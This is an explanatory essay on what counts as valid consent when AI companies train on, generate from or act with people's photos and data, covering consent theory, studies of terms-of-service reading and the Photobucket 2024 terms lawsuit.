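# What counts as valid consent when AI systems use a person's likeness or data

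## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them or infringe their rights. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on it when they collect photographs, posts and voice recordings to build their models, and when they let the models produce new pictures and speech of real people. Some now also sell assistants that need a customer's consent to send messages or buy things through the customer's accounts. This consent usually rests on standard-form terms, which one party writes and offers to everyone without negotiation. Courts, legislators and philosophers disagree about how much such terms can permit.

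Suppose Ruth joins a photo-sharing service by entering her name and email address and pressing a button marked "Join". In small print under the button, the company states that joining means accepting its terms of service, and it links to them. Ruth does not open the link, and experiments on reading suggest that hardly anyone would. One clause allows the company to use whatever members upload to operate, improve and promote the service. Two years later, the company trains an image model on her holiday photographs, sells advertisers generated pictures of her holding their products, and has its new assistant write to her contacts in her name, inviting them to join. Ruth objects each time, and each time the company replies that she agreed when she clicked "Join".

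### How consent changes what others may do

Philosophers class consent as a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by an exercise of will. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compared it with promising. Someone who promises takes on an obligation, whereas someone who consents creates a right for another person. Consent can change what an act counts as even when the physical act stays the same. Hurd's *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005) gives examples: with consent, a trespass becomes a dinner party, and the commercial taking of a name and likeness becomes a biography. (A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, including face, voice and name.) So if Ruth did not validly consent to the advertisements, the company took something she had a right to withhold, but if she did, the company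 did not wrong her in that way by using the same pictures.

Consent removes one particular complaint against an act and leaves any others in place. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes the case of a traveller who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. The owner's consent releases the traveller from a duty not to take the car, but taking it might still be wrong, for example because the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car. Renzo also argues that the power to consent serves both parties. The owner controls who may use her things, and the traveller can find out beforehand whether he is about to wrong somebody. A company has the same interest in knowing whether it is about to wrong its members, which is a legitimate reason to want a recorded click from each of them.

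A click might do less than give permission. *The Normative Force of Consent* (Hurd, 2024) surveys eight accounts of consent's force. On two of them, consent only bars the person from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. The other six treat consent as real permission. Much of what companies say in defence of their terms would establish only the bar on complaint. It is easier to show that Ruth is badly placed to object than to show that she permitted the use.

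### The conditions of validity

Consent is valid when it succeeds in giving permission. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty, and reports that bioethicists commonly list five conditions for it: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the giving of consent itself. Scope belongs on the list too, because people always consent to something in particular.

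Capacity is the ability to weigh the decision at hand. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that, as a known side effect, makes people think less clearly and worry less about risk. The patient then agrees to an operation, but the consent is invalid because the physician reduced the patient's ability to weigh the decision. Hurd counts youth among the things that can deprive consent of its moral force, so a ten-year-old who enters a false year of birth and presses "Join" raises the same problem.

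Dougherty describes a physician who does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will cause sterility. The patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the consent form. Dougherty argues that people who ask for consent often have a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, and that they cannot rely on a choice made because they neglected that duty. If the missing fact would have made no difference to the patient's decision, he could complain of negligence, but his consent would still be valid.

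Online, even users who read the terms can give uninformed consent, because a company may break its own terms. In March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the dating app OkCupid had given an unrelated company access to users' photographs and location data, contrary to its own privacy policy. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the app gave nearly three million photographs to Clarifai, an AI company, without restricting their use or notifying users.

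Philosophers disagree about how much of a company's disclosure users must understand for their consent to be valid. Some say a person must understand the purposes, risks and alternatives. Others think it is enough that the company takes reasonable steps to disclose these and the person has a basic idea of what they are agreeing to. Even on the more lenient view, Ruth can argue that her consent was not valid, because "improve the service" is a poor description of a picture of her holding up a bottle of shampoo.

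Consent is most clearly involuntary when it is given under threat. Dougherty imagines an officer who tells an innocent protester to join a research study or go to prison. Terms of service seldom involve such threats. Critics usually object that people have no meaningful alternative to the service, or that its design makes it addictive. These objections are harder to assess, because a choice can be free even when the alternative is unattractive. In *Online consent*, Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) defend consent to unread terms, but they concede that they answer only the objection about missing information, which leaves the objection about freedom unanswered.

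Assent is the outward sign of agreement: a click, a signature or, on some accounts, continued use. Theories differ on whether consent strictly requires it. Renzo describes a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son goes to take money from his car, and who silently decides to let him have it. People who think consent is a state of mind can say the son took the money with consent, but people who think it requires communication, or at least an attempt at it, cannot. A company with millions of members cannot know their silent decisions, so in practice it needs an outward sign. Some companies don't ask for one. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) cites Clearview AI, which gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites for a facial recognition system without telling the people in them.

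A person can also give the sign of consent without choosing to consent. Hurd discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm. On Hurd's reading, she did not realise that she was about to get an injection. Hurd would excuse the doctor because he had every reason to think the woman agreed, but maintains that he violated her rights. Ruth's click is somewhat like the outstretched arm. But the doctor had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, while a company that knows how few members open its terms has good reason to suspect one.

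Finally, the scope of consent is the set of uses it permits. In her *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard asks whether a friend she lets stay in her summer home may bring a partner or a dog. One answer depends on what the owner privately intended, and another on what she successfully communicated. Dougherty argues that an act falls within the consent if reliable evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent that way, including evidence the friend had a duty to gather, which the friend can often do by asking. Woodard objects that this standard is demanding and hard to apply, because the two sides will disagree about which evidence is reasonable. Her objection is fair in the friend's case, but it seems less pressing for a company that could put one more question on a screen before selling pictures of Ruth.

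A lawsuit against LinkedIn shows that a fairly clear act of consent may not cover everything a company does afterwards. According to the order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, new members could let LinkedIn import their email contacts, on a page where the company promised not to email anyone without permission. A later page listed the contacts who had not yet joined, with every box already ticked; one screenshot showed 1,132 people selected. When a member pressed "Add to Network", LinkedIn sent each selected contact an invitation in the member's name, then up to two reminders, a week apart, the last of which could include the member's photograph. Judge Lucy Koh concluded that members had consented to the invitation but had plausibly alleged that they did not consent to the reminders, which she thought could injure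 their reputations, Courthouse News reported. She was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations before any trial, and LinkedIn denied all wrongdoing, according to the settlement notice.

### Contract, enforcement and moral permission

"She agreed to the terms" can answer any of three questions, and people who argue about AI and consent often slide between them.

The first question is whether Ruth and the company formed a contract. American courts generally ask whether she had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. She need not have read them. The second question is whether a court will enforce a particular term. It may refuse because a statute prevents enforcement, or under the doctrine of unconscionability, which covers grossly unfair terms that one side obtained without giving the other a meaningful choice. The last question is whether Ruth gave the company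 morally valid permission, which depends on whether the conditions above were met.

Valid consent and a binding contract can each exist without the other. If Ruth tells a friend to go ahead and use her photograph on a poster, she has given valid permission but probably made no contract. She may also have a binding contract with the photo service and still not have permitted the training. Some statutes also separate the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under India's data protection act, consent must be specific and cover only what the stated purpose requires. Any part that goes further is void, and a new purpose, including model training, generally needs fresh consent. European law also sets its own conditions for consent, but allows some uses of personal data without it.

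### Training, generating and acting

Training means building a model from a person's data, generating means producing new material that depicts or imitates them, and acting means doing things in their name. Ruth's company relied on one clause for all three. The three uses differ a good deal in what she could have foreseen when she joined and in what anyone can undo if she changes her mind.

A person can know that her photographs will be used to train a model, but not what later versions of the model will be able to do. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that the data's influence stays in the model's parameters after the company deletes the files, and that removing it may require retraining the whole model. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods to remove the influence of selected data, but these are still hard to apply at scale. The Next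 Web reported that Clarifai says it has deleted both the OkCupid photographs and the facial recognition models it trained on them. The deletion came about twelve years after the transfer and followed a federal investigation. The developer of a large general-purpose system would be far less willing to delete its models for one person.

How well people can foresee what they are consenting to varies most when AI generates new content. A company could show Ruth a finished advertisement before asking for her consent, and she would then know nearly everything relevant. If she gave open permission to generate, she could foresee much less. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records for audiobook narration and whose cloned voice could then be used to deliver hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice. Such a clone is a digital replica, a realistic, computer-made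 version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The company can stop producing new recordings at any time, but it cannot recall copies that other people have saved.

An AI system's actions in a user's name can be hard to control even when the user assigns one narrow task and cuts off access afterwards. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how one request can set off a cascade of smaller actions across other services and AI agents, some of which may carry on as if consent were still in force. Recipients may already have stored the user's data by the time access ends, and a sent email or payment is hard to take back. For this reason, *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that permission cover one task at a time, with separate confirmation for irreversible transfers, legally binding submissions and messages that materially affect third parties. The assistant's invitations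 from Ruth might fall into the last category.

### How much a standard-form click can permit

One position is that assent after fair notice is enough for valid consent. Chomanski and Lauwaert base it on a right not to know, which they take from medical ethics. They borrow the example of a Jehovah's Witness who wants doctors to do everything possible for him but asks not to hear whether that includes a blood transfusion. His consent seems valid even though he has chosen ignorance. A web user who could open the policy with one click but decides not to makes a similar choice. The user also isn't wholly ignorant, since 89% of respondents in a survey they cite knew that Google collects personal information about them. They claim only that such consent is presumed valid, and allow that a severe enough loss of autonomy could defeat the presumption. The survey also supports less than Ruth's company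 would need, because people who know about tracking and targeted advertising know roughly what kind of thing they have left unread but did not necessarily expect an image generator.

Others argue that identity needs separate and specific consent. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all the creative workers wanted companies to ask before training on their work. Many also worried about what the technology might become, so a single request at the outset is a poor guide to their later wishes. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes checking every use of a likeness against the purpose, channel and duration that the person allowed, and honouring withdrawal. Ren tested part of this on five commercial AI systems, using a licence record for only his own face. When explicitly told to require valid authorisation, the systems approved none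 of 540 requests that lacked it. Without that instruction, they complied with 12 of 75. The pilot is small, but it suggests that a specific permission protects people more reliably when the system is told to check for it. A more basic problem with separate consent is that people can click through a separate box as carelessly as through the main terms.

A third group thinks some uses are too open-ended for any consent to cover. Pistilli and Trevelin accept that a person can consent to the initial use of her data for training, but deny that she can meaningfully consent to the countless outputs that might follow, because neither she nor the developer can foresee them. One reply is that people consent under ignorance all the time. Chomanski and Lauwaert mention marriage and the choice of a career, and Dougherty thinks it possible to consent to a surprise. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional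 Approach to Consent* (2024) develops this reply. It grants that nobody can know how an evolving AI system will behave, but argues that imperfectly informed consent can still be valid where institutions protect the person's autonomy. If that is right, whether Ruth's consent is valid depends partly on facts she never had to consider when she joined, such as whether a regulator polices the company and whether she can get her pictures taken down.

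## Experiments on whether people read the terms they accept

Ruth pressed "Join" without opening the terms. If she had opened them, she might have read only a few lines. She might have read everything but misunderstood the clause about improving the service, or understood it but forgotten it by the time the company trained its image model two years later. Opening, reading, understanding and remembering are separate steps, and researchers measure them in different ways. Web logs record who opened a document, timers roughly indicate who read it, and quizzes test what people understood.

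### How many people open and read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) provides good evidence on whether people shopping for software open the licence. The researchers used browsing logs from a panel of US households that had let a research company record every page they visited. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the sites of 66 companies that sold software or gave it away. The researchers left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" to a licence at the checkout, so opening the licence was optional throughout their sample. They counted one second on the licence page as opening it.

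Visitors opened the licence in only 55 of 120,545 visits to retailers of at least two pages (0.05%). Many of those visitors may never have meant to buy anything, so the researchers also looked at people who had started to pay. When they combined each person's visits over the month, 6 of 3,534 such shoppers (0.17%) had opened the licence. No other definition of a retail shopper gave a higher figure. The few who opened a retailer's licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it, although the average licence was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read. The later published version, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

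These shoppers had to look for the licence, whereas Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch showed participants the terms in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016). The participants were 543 undergraduates in a communications class, according to Jeff Sovern on a consumer law blog. They heard that their university was working with a new social network, NameDrop, and wanted them to evaluate it before its launch, according to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016). NameDrop did not exist. A "quick join" option let the students skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

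Under NameDrop's terms, the company would share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and users would hand over their first-born child as payment. For users without children, the obligation ran until 2050. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of participants missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms. People who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than people who accepted. In a 2022 follow-up with 500 people aged 50 or over, 83% agreed to give up a kidney or an eyeball, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

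The reading times in the NameDrop experiment are perhaps stronger evidence than the absurd clauses that made it famous, because 73 seconds is too short to read a half-hour document. Students who accepted the clauses had reason to trust a network that their university seemed to endorse, and anyone who noticed the first-born clause could have taken it for a joke, since no court would enforce it.

The two studies found very different rates of people opening the terms. About a quarter of the NameDrop students passed up the quick option, while fewer than one in 500 software shoppers opened the terms. A 2019 report by the Behavioural Insights Team for the UK government cites earlier estimates that range from under 1% to roughly 20%. Some of this variation probably comes from where companies put the terms. People can easily ignore a link at the bottom of a page, but they at least glance at a document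 they have to pass to reach the sign-up button. Obar argues that service providers share the blame when people agree without reading, because they design the screens that hurry people past the policy.

### How long reading would take

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked what would happen if Americans read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, that takes about ten minutes. From audience data they estimated that the average user visits 1,462 different sites a year:

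10 minutes × 1,462 sites ≈ 244 hours a year

The paper's inputs produce a reading time of 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, although its conclusion gives 201 hours. It values the time at $781 billion a year across the US, when all US online advertising was worth about $21 billion. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, based on an online study in which 212 participants needed about six minutes to find one basic fact in a policy.

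The estimate includes every site a person visits, even for a moment, and few people would think they needed to study the privacy policy of a page with one recipe on it. Someone who uses AI services has fewer documents to read, but they may be longer and may change more often. The calculation is easy to adapt:

hours a year = words × services × readings ÷ (words per minute × 60)

Suppose Ruth signs up for an AI assistant whose privacy policy and terms are together as long as NameDrop's, which is about 12,250 words based on the reading times Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch give. Reading them once takes her 49 minutes. If she uses ten services with documents of that length, she needs a little over eight hours. If each company revises its documents twice in the year and she rereads them each time, she needs 24.5 hours in total. The length, the number of services and the number of revisions are assumptions,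 but some rereading is realistic. Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) examined 86 generative AI tools. All had online terms, and the overwhelming majority of those terms let the provider change them at any time.

Time cannot be the whole explanation, because a day a year, though a lot to ask, is a tenth of McDonald and Cranor's figure and less than many people spend choosing a holiday. Unlike someone comparing hotels, who can book a different one, someone reading terms of service can usually only accept them or leave.

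### Whether a few readers protect everyone else

Ruth might be protected from harsh terms she did not read if enough other customers read them. Economists call this the informed-minority argument, and Bakos and colleagues designed their study to test it. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde gave the best-known version in 1979. In it, a seller offers everyone the same terms and cannot tell which customers have read them. If a harsh term drives away enough of the readers, the lost sales cost the seller more than the term saves, so the seller offers good terms to everyone, including people who never read them. Scholars have used the argument to resist regulation, and some courts have relied on it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a restriction in a software licence and wrote that a market economy protects consumers through competition among vendors rather than revision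 by judges.

The argument works only if there are enough readers, and a simplified version of the model used by Bakos and colleagues shows how many that is. Let *p* be the price and *c* the extra cost per sale of offering good terms, and let *r* be the share of customers who read. To keep things simple, assume the product costs nothing else to supply. Assume also, in the argument's favour, that every reader refuses to buy on bad terms. With good terms the seller earns *p* − *c* from each customer. With bad terms it earns *p*, but only from the non-readers, which averages (1 − *r*)*p* per customer. Good terms pay when

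*p* − *c* ≥ (1 − *r*)*p*, which simplifies to *r* ≥ *c*/*p*.

For a seller to gain from offering good terms, the share of shoppers who read them must be at least as large as the cost of those terms as a share of the price. The researchers estimated that cost from one important term, a year of maintenance and support, at about 20% of the price, so about 20% of shoppers would have to read. Judging from the logs, about 0.1% do, which is 200 times too few. If a $50 program has 1,000 buyers and two of them read the licence, good terms would cost the seller $10,000, while losing both readers would cost $100.

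*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler's study of software shoppers, found that people who read a licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided it was. Displaying the licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Shoppers also rarely learned about the terms second-hand. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular consumer and technology sites that might discuss licences, and in 148,552 visits to software companies they found three shoppers who had looked at such information.

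None of this shows that the terms were bad. Bakos and colleagues point out that concern for their reputations may keep sellers from imposing harsher terms, though their data cannot test this. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier study of 647 software licences found that almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules do, but not all gave buyers only the legal minimum, so something was restraining some sellers. Reputation could also restrain an AI company, since a journalist who finds an alarming clause can tell millions of people about it. But this is a different mechanism from customers reading the terms, and it protects people only from terms that are newsworthy.

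The informed-minority argument looks even weaker for AI training. A company that promised not to train on its members' photographs would lose whatever the photographs are worth to it, and that loss is part of *c*. The more valuable the data, the more readers it would take to make the promise worthwhile. Those readers would also have to want what everyone else wants, as the contract scholar Clayton Gillette has stressed, because a careful reader who is happy to train an image model does not help Ruth.

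### Whether clearer terms produce understanding

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) used a survey experiment to test the drafting techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for making terms shorter and plainer, along with warning boxes that point out the least expected practices. An early abstract reproduced in *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015) lists respondents' willingness to disclose personal information among the outcomes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton concluded that none of the techniques informed people better or changed what they did. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, and the two worried that readers would distrust a result that suited them, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any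 data, as University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* recounts.

A 2025 FTC paper co-written by Eric Spurlino suggests otherwise. In its experiments, participants had money at stake in their decisions about privacy disclosures, and succinct, focused wording significantly improved those decisions. The two results may be compatible. Clear wording helps people who are trying to understand, and payment gives them a reason to try that someone who wants to get into an app doesn't have.

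*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how far apart the stages can be. In the study, 293 parents of young children imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app, and each saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs. They had to scroll to the end before they could continue. They then took a six-question quiz, which required five correct answers to pass, and decided whether to consent.

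In the plain-text group, every parent scrolled through the whole policy, but the median parent spent ten seconds on it, and 17.4% passed the quiz. The highest pass rate on the first attempt was 41.7%, for a design that showed short illustrated slides after the policy, but no design reliably beat plain text after correction for multiple comparisons. In three of the designs, parents who failed could reread the material and retake the quiz. Two thirds of them improved their scores, but only 29 of 113 passed. Yet 85% of all participants said they understood the app's privacy terms.

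The other three designs let parents consent whatever their quiz score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed, so a company with only a record of clicks could not have told the two groups apart. Since nearly all the parents who understood the policy accepted it, perhaps most of the others would have accepted it too if they had understood it. By Dougherty's test, their misunderstanding would then not invalidate their consent. That reasoning works for a children's app with fairly ordinary terms, but not for a clause that most people would reject once they understood it.

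The decision was hypothetical, which may have made the parents careless, and most people who began the study dropped out, usually near the start. In Ruth's case, memory matters as much as first understanding, and the scores probably overstate what a parent would remember a year later, because the quiz came right after the policy.

People are also poor judges of their own attention. *Designing for Understanding* (2026), an eye-tracking study of privacy disclosures, found that participants felt about equally attentive whatever the layout, although their eye movements differed. On average, they answered 63% of the questions correctly, ranging from 87.5% on personalised advertising to 27.1% on two-factor authentication. The layout made no significant difference to their scores, but people who looked at the text for longer tended to score higher. Users who tick a box marked "I have read and understood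 the terms" may therefore be sincere but wrong.

### Settings for AI training

People often give or refuse AI products permission to train on their data through a setting, which is frequently already on. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), users complained that chatbots shared their data for training by default and that the controls were hard to find. One reported that the name of ChatGPT's setting had changed from one that mentioned model training to one about improving the model for everyone, while the guides still used the old name. A person could read the new name carefully and not realise that the setting was about training on their conversations.

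Few people seem to opt out of model training, even for sensitive conversations. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined people who talk to chatbots for emotional support. Among participants who were shown an opt-out from model training, 14% had used one in earlier conversations of this kind. The other 86% were not necessarily willing to have their conversations used for training. One participant said they did not know enough about how companies train models to make an informed decision, and others were unsure whether their conversations would train only their own chatbot or a model that everyone uses.

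Some users learn that AI companies are training on their data long after the training has begun. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media comments, including one from a person horrified to discover that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts and comments for two years. Another commenter complained that, to opt out, users had to send screenshots showing that the company's models had their personal information. People angry enough to post are not a representative sample, so the comments cannot show how common such surprises are. But they show that an unchanged setting can reflect ignorance or a tedious opt-out process as easily as a decision.

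### What lay people count as consent

Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) found that the public mostly disagrees with philosophers who require understanding for valid consent. Sommers gave American adults short stories in which a person agrees to something after someone who knows their condition for agreeing lies that it has been met. In one story, a seller falsely tells homebuyers that a house has no termites. Participants rated whether the buyers had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much), and the average was 73. In another, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her he is single. The average rating for her consent was 77, and only 12 of 100 participants chose a number below 50.

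Participants rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness, but still thought that the woman had consented. Sommers found the same pattern for surgery, police searches and medical research, and again when she gave five of the stories to a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Her later experiments suggest that the ratings reflect more than a loose use of the word "consent". Participants treated agreement under deception as giving real permission, but mostly denied that coerced or incapacitated people had consented. A lie about the nature of the activity also counted against consent more than a lie about a side issue.

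*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) offers an explanation. Lay people seem to care more about whether a person was capable of making an autonomous decision than about whether the person actually made one. On that view Ruth, a competent adult who could have opened the link, probably consented. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers), participants considered sellers who had lied about what a contract said. The lie made little difference to whether participants thought the written contract would or should be enforced. Telling them about laws against deceptive selling changed their views only partly.

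Sommers does not claim that the majority is right about consent, and her stories concern spoken lies rather than unread terms. Her findings matter more for what happens after people accept terms, because those who believe that a click settles whether they consented are less likely to complain, even when they have a good case. A company that receives few complaints may then conclude that its members agreed to everything.

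### When not reading is reasonable

Not reading the terms is often sensible, because they deal with unlikely events, the reader cannot change them, and the next service may well have similar ones. Bakos and colleagues found that very few visitors opened software licences, but saw signs that people chose when to read them for roughly these reasons. Visitors opened the licences of free software, which is sometimes a little suspicious, in 0.14% of visits, compared with 0.05% for paid software. They were also more likely to check the licences of small companies than those of large ones.

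A person can sensibly decide not to read the terms and still consent to them. They may be exercising the right not to know that Chomanski and Lauwaert defend. Kim notes in *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright* that courts do not insist on reading either. The fact that almost nobody reads the terms therefore does not establish that almost nobody consents, because reading rates alone cannot show that a given user did not want the service on the terms offered.

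But people's reason for not reading the terms also limits what they consent to by clicking. Skipping the terms makes sense if one expects them to be roughly what such services usually require. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn relied on this idea in 1960 when he argued that a person who signs a standard form gives "blanket assent" to its reasonable terms, read or unread. The NameDrop students gave this kind of assent. They agreed to join a social network, but nobody supposes that they gave it permission to take their children.

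The experiments do show that a company cannot treat a click as evidence that a member knew about a particular clause. Most people who accept terms have not read them, and many who have looked at them cannot answer basic questions about them. Ruth's click is decent evidence that she wanted an account and accepted the usual conditions of having one. To show that she also agreed to appear in a shampoo advertisement, the company would need evidence that she knew about this use of her likeness, or a good reason why she should have expected it.

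## Photobucket's 2024 terms and consent by silence

In 2024 the photo-hosting company Photobucket sought permission from people who had not logged in for ten years or more, and counted those who did nothing as having agreed. Four people sued. In March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer of the federal district court in Colorado ruled that one had accepted the new terms by failing to object, but that the other three had not accepted them.

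### The old accounts and the new terms

Photobucket opened in 2003. Sites such as MySpace could not yet store pictures, so people uploaded photographs to Photobucket and posted links to them. Over two decades the company collected roughly 13 billion photographs, according to Courthouse News' *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold*. In 2017 it began charging more than the market rate for hosting, and most users left. Photobucket kept their photographs, according to law professor Eric Goldman in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*. By April 2024 it was in talks to license its content to generative AI companies for training, according to PetaPixel's *Photobucket Sued for Licensing Billions of Users' Images to Train AI* (2024).

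In 2024 Photobucket emailed the owners of old accounts to ask whether it should keep or delete them. According to Goldman, users who clicked a link in the email had to go through the new terms first, even if they only wanted to delete their account.

Photobucket's *Important Updates to Terms of Use, Privacy*, dated July 15, 2024, gave users a week's notice of new terms. From July 22, the company could license or sell their public uploads to other companies. Those companies could scan the pictures and extract biometric information, meaning physical features such as measurements of the body. They could do this "solely" for AI and machine learning training "and the subsequent uses derived therefrom". Users could not tell from that wording whether those uses would be a facial recognition system, an image generator or something else.

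Users had until September 5, 45 days from July 22, to opt out. Anyone who refused the biometric policy would lose their account and every photograph in it, and Photobucket advised them to download their pictures first. Users could opt out of a new arbitration clause separately. Doing nothing counted as agreement, even for someone who had only left photographs on the site since 2008, because Photobucket defined "continuing to use" its services to include having it store their pictures. Users could still opt out after the deadline, but only for the future.

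### What each side says happened

Mac Pierce, a Chicago artist, filed the lawsuit in December 2024 with Niki Hughes, Sean Hughes and Valerie Cumming. They allege that Photobucket presented itself as a storage service, promised to respect users' rights in their pictures, and never warned them about biometrics or machine learning. They also allege that emails from May and June 2024 deceptively concealed that users would have to accept the biometric policy to get into their accounts, and that Photobucket would start disclosing their data to third parties after the 45 days. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs cite emails telling Pierce that his photographs might already have been sold for AI training.

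Photobucket denies that it sold anything. In its December 2025 motion to dismiss, Photobucket (2025) cited declarations that it had not licensed images for biometric analysis or for generating AI images, and did not intend to. It added that the plaintiffs had conceded that no such licence existed. It also argued that the emails could not have deceived anyone about a policy that was not yet in force. The declarations come from Photobucket's side, but nobody has produced evidence of a sale, so the dispute is about a permission that Photobucket claimed but says it never used.

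### How online terms are formed and changed

American courts apply the relevant state's general contract law to decide whether someone accepted online terms. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated this in a dispute over SimpliSafe's home security systems. Unless the user actually knew about the terms, the notice must usually be reasonably conspicuous and the act of agreement unambiguous.

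Small details of a sign-up screen can decide whether a user is bound by a site's terms. Fenwick's *That's a Wrap* describes how the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer of the fitness company ClassPass to its terms. She had passed through three sign-up screens, but the judges held that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". They spoke more favourably of sites that put the notice above the button users press to proceed. Ruth's company put its notice below the "Join" button, so it might struggle to show even that it has a contract with her.

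In principle, changing the terms requires a new offer and a new acceptance. Companies try to simplify this by including a change clause in the original terms, as most providers of AI tools do. They then announce each change and treat continued use as acceptance. According to Proskauer's *California Court Refuses to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Suit Against Facebook* (2016), a court accepted this approach in 2016, holding that Facebook users had agreed to its current terms by continuing to use the site after notice of them. The court still let the users' biometric claims proceed. Dropbox emailed its users about a new arbitration clause, but a court refused to send one customer's case to arbitration after he said he had never read any of the updated terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022) treats the Dropbox decision as a warning to other companies.

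Contract law does not normally treat silence as agreement. Silence is weaker than continued use, which is at least a form of conduct. In the English case *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862), an uncle wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his own unless he heard otherwise. The nephew did not reply, and the court held that there was no sale, because one person cannot force another to choose between answering and being bound. American law makes exceptions, for example where earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect an objection. European data protection law does not count inactivity as consent, though it permits some uses on an opt-out basis.

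Silence can express real consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who moves next week's board meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, provided that they know their silence will count, have enough time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer badly for objecting. Photobucket gave people plenty of time, but an email sent to an address from 2006 may reach nobody, and users had no way to refuse the biometric policy while keeping their storage.

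### The ruling of March 10, 2026

Photobucket asked Brimmer to send the case to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides instead of a court. The company relied on the arbitration clause in its 2024 terms, so he had to determine whether each plaintiff had accepted those terms.

Pierce had agreed to Photobucket's 2008 terms, under which "continued use" of the site meant acceptance of any changes. He had not logged in since 2014. Brimmer held that a reasonable person who had not logged in for nearly ten years would not think he was still using the site just because he had not removed his photographs. Pierce had therefore not accepted the 2024 terms. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Photobucket's July notice, under which storage alone counted as use.

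Cumming and Photobucket disagreed about when she had opened her account and last used it, but agreed that she had accepted the 2013 terms and had not used the site after that year. Under those terms, a user accepted a change by using the site after it took effect. Brimmer concluded that Cumming had not done so, for the same reason as in Pierce's case.

Ms. Hughes had not logged in since at least 2011, but Brimmer held that she had accepted the 2024 terms. He treated her as bound by the 2006 version, in which Photobucket "advised" users to check its website periodically for changes, and he read this advice as an obligation. If she had checked in 2024, she would have learned that she had 45 days to opt out and that Photobucket would take her silence as acceptance. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) describes this as constructive notice,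 meaning the law treats a person as knowing something whether or not she does. Ms. Hughes also admitted that she had received emails about the coming changes, though she had paid no attention to them.

According to Photobucket's own motion, the plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that Pierce and Hughes both joined in 2011. If Hughes did join then, she presumably saw the same 2008 terms as Pierce and should have won for the same reason he did.

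Mr. Hughes never had an account. He was in the case because Ms. Hughes had uploaded photographs of him. Brimmer ruled that Mr. Hughes was not a third-party beneficiary (an outsider whom a contract is intended to benefit) of any version of the terms, and that the arbitration clause did not bind him.

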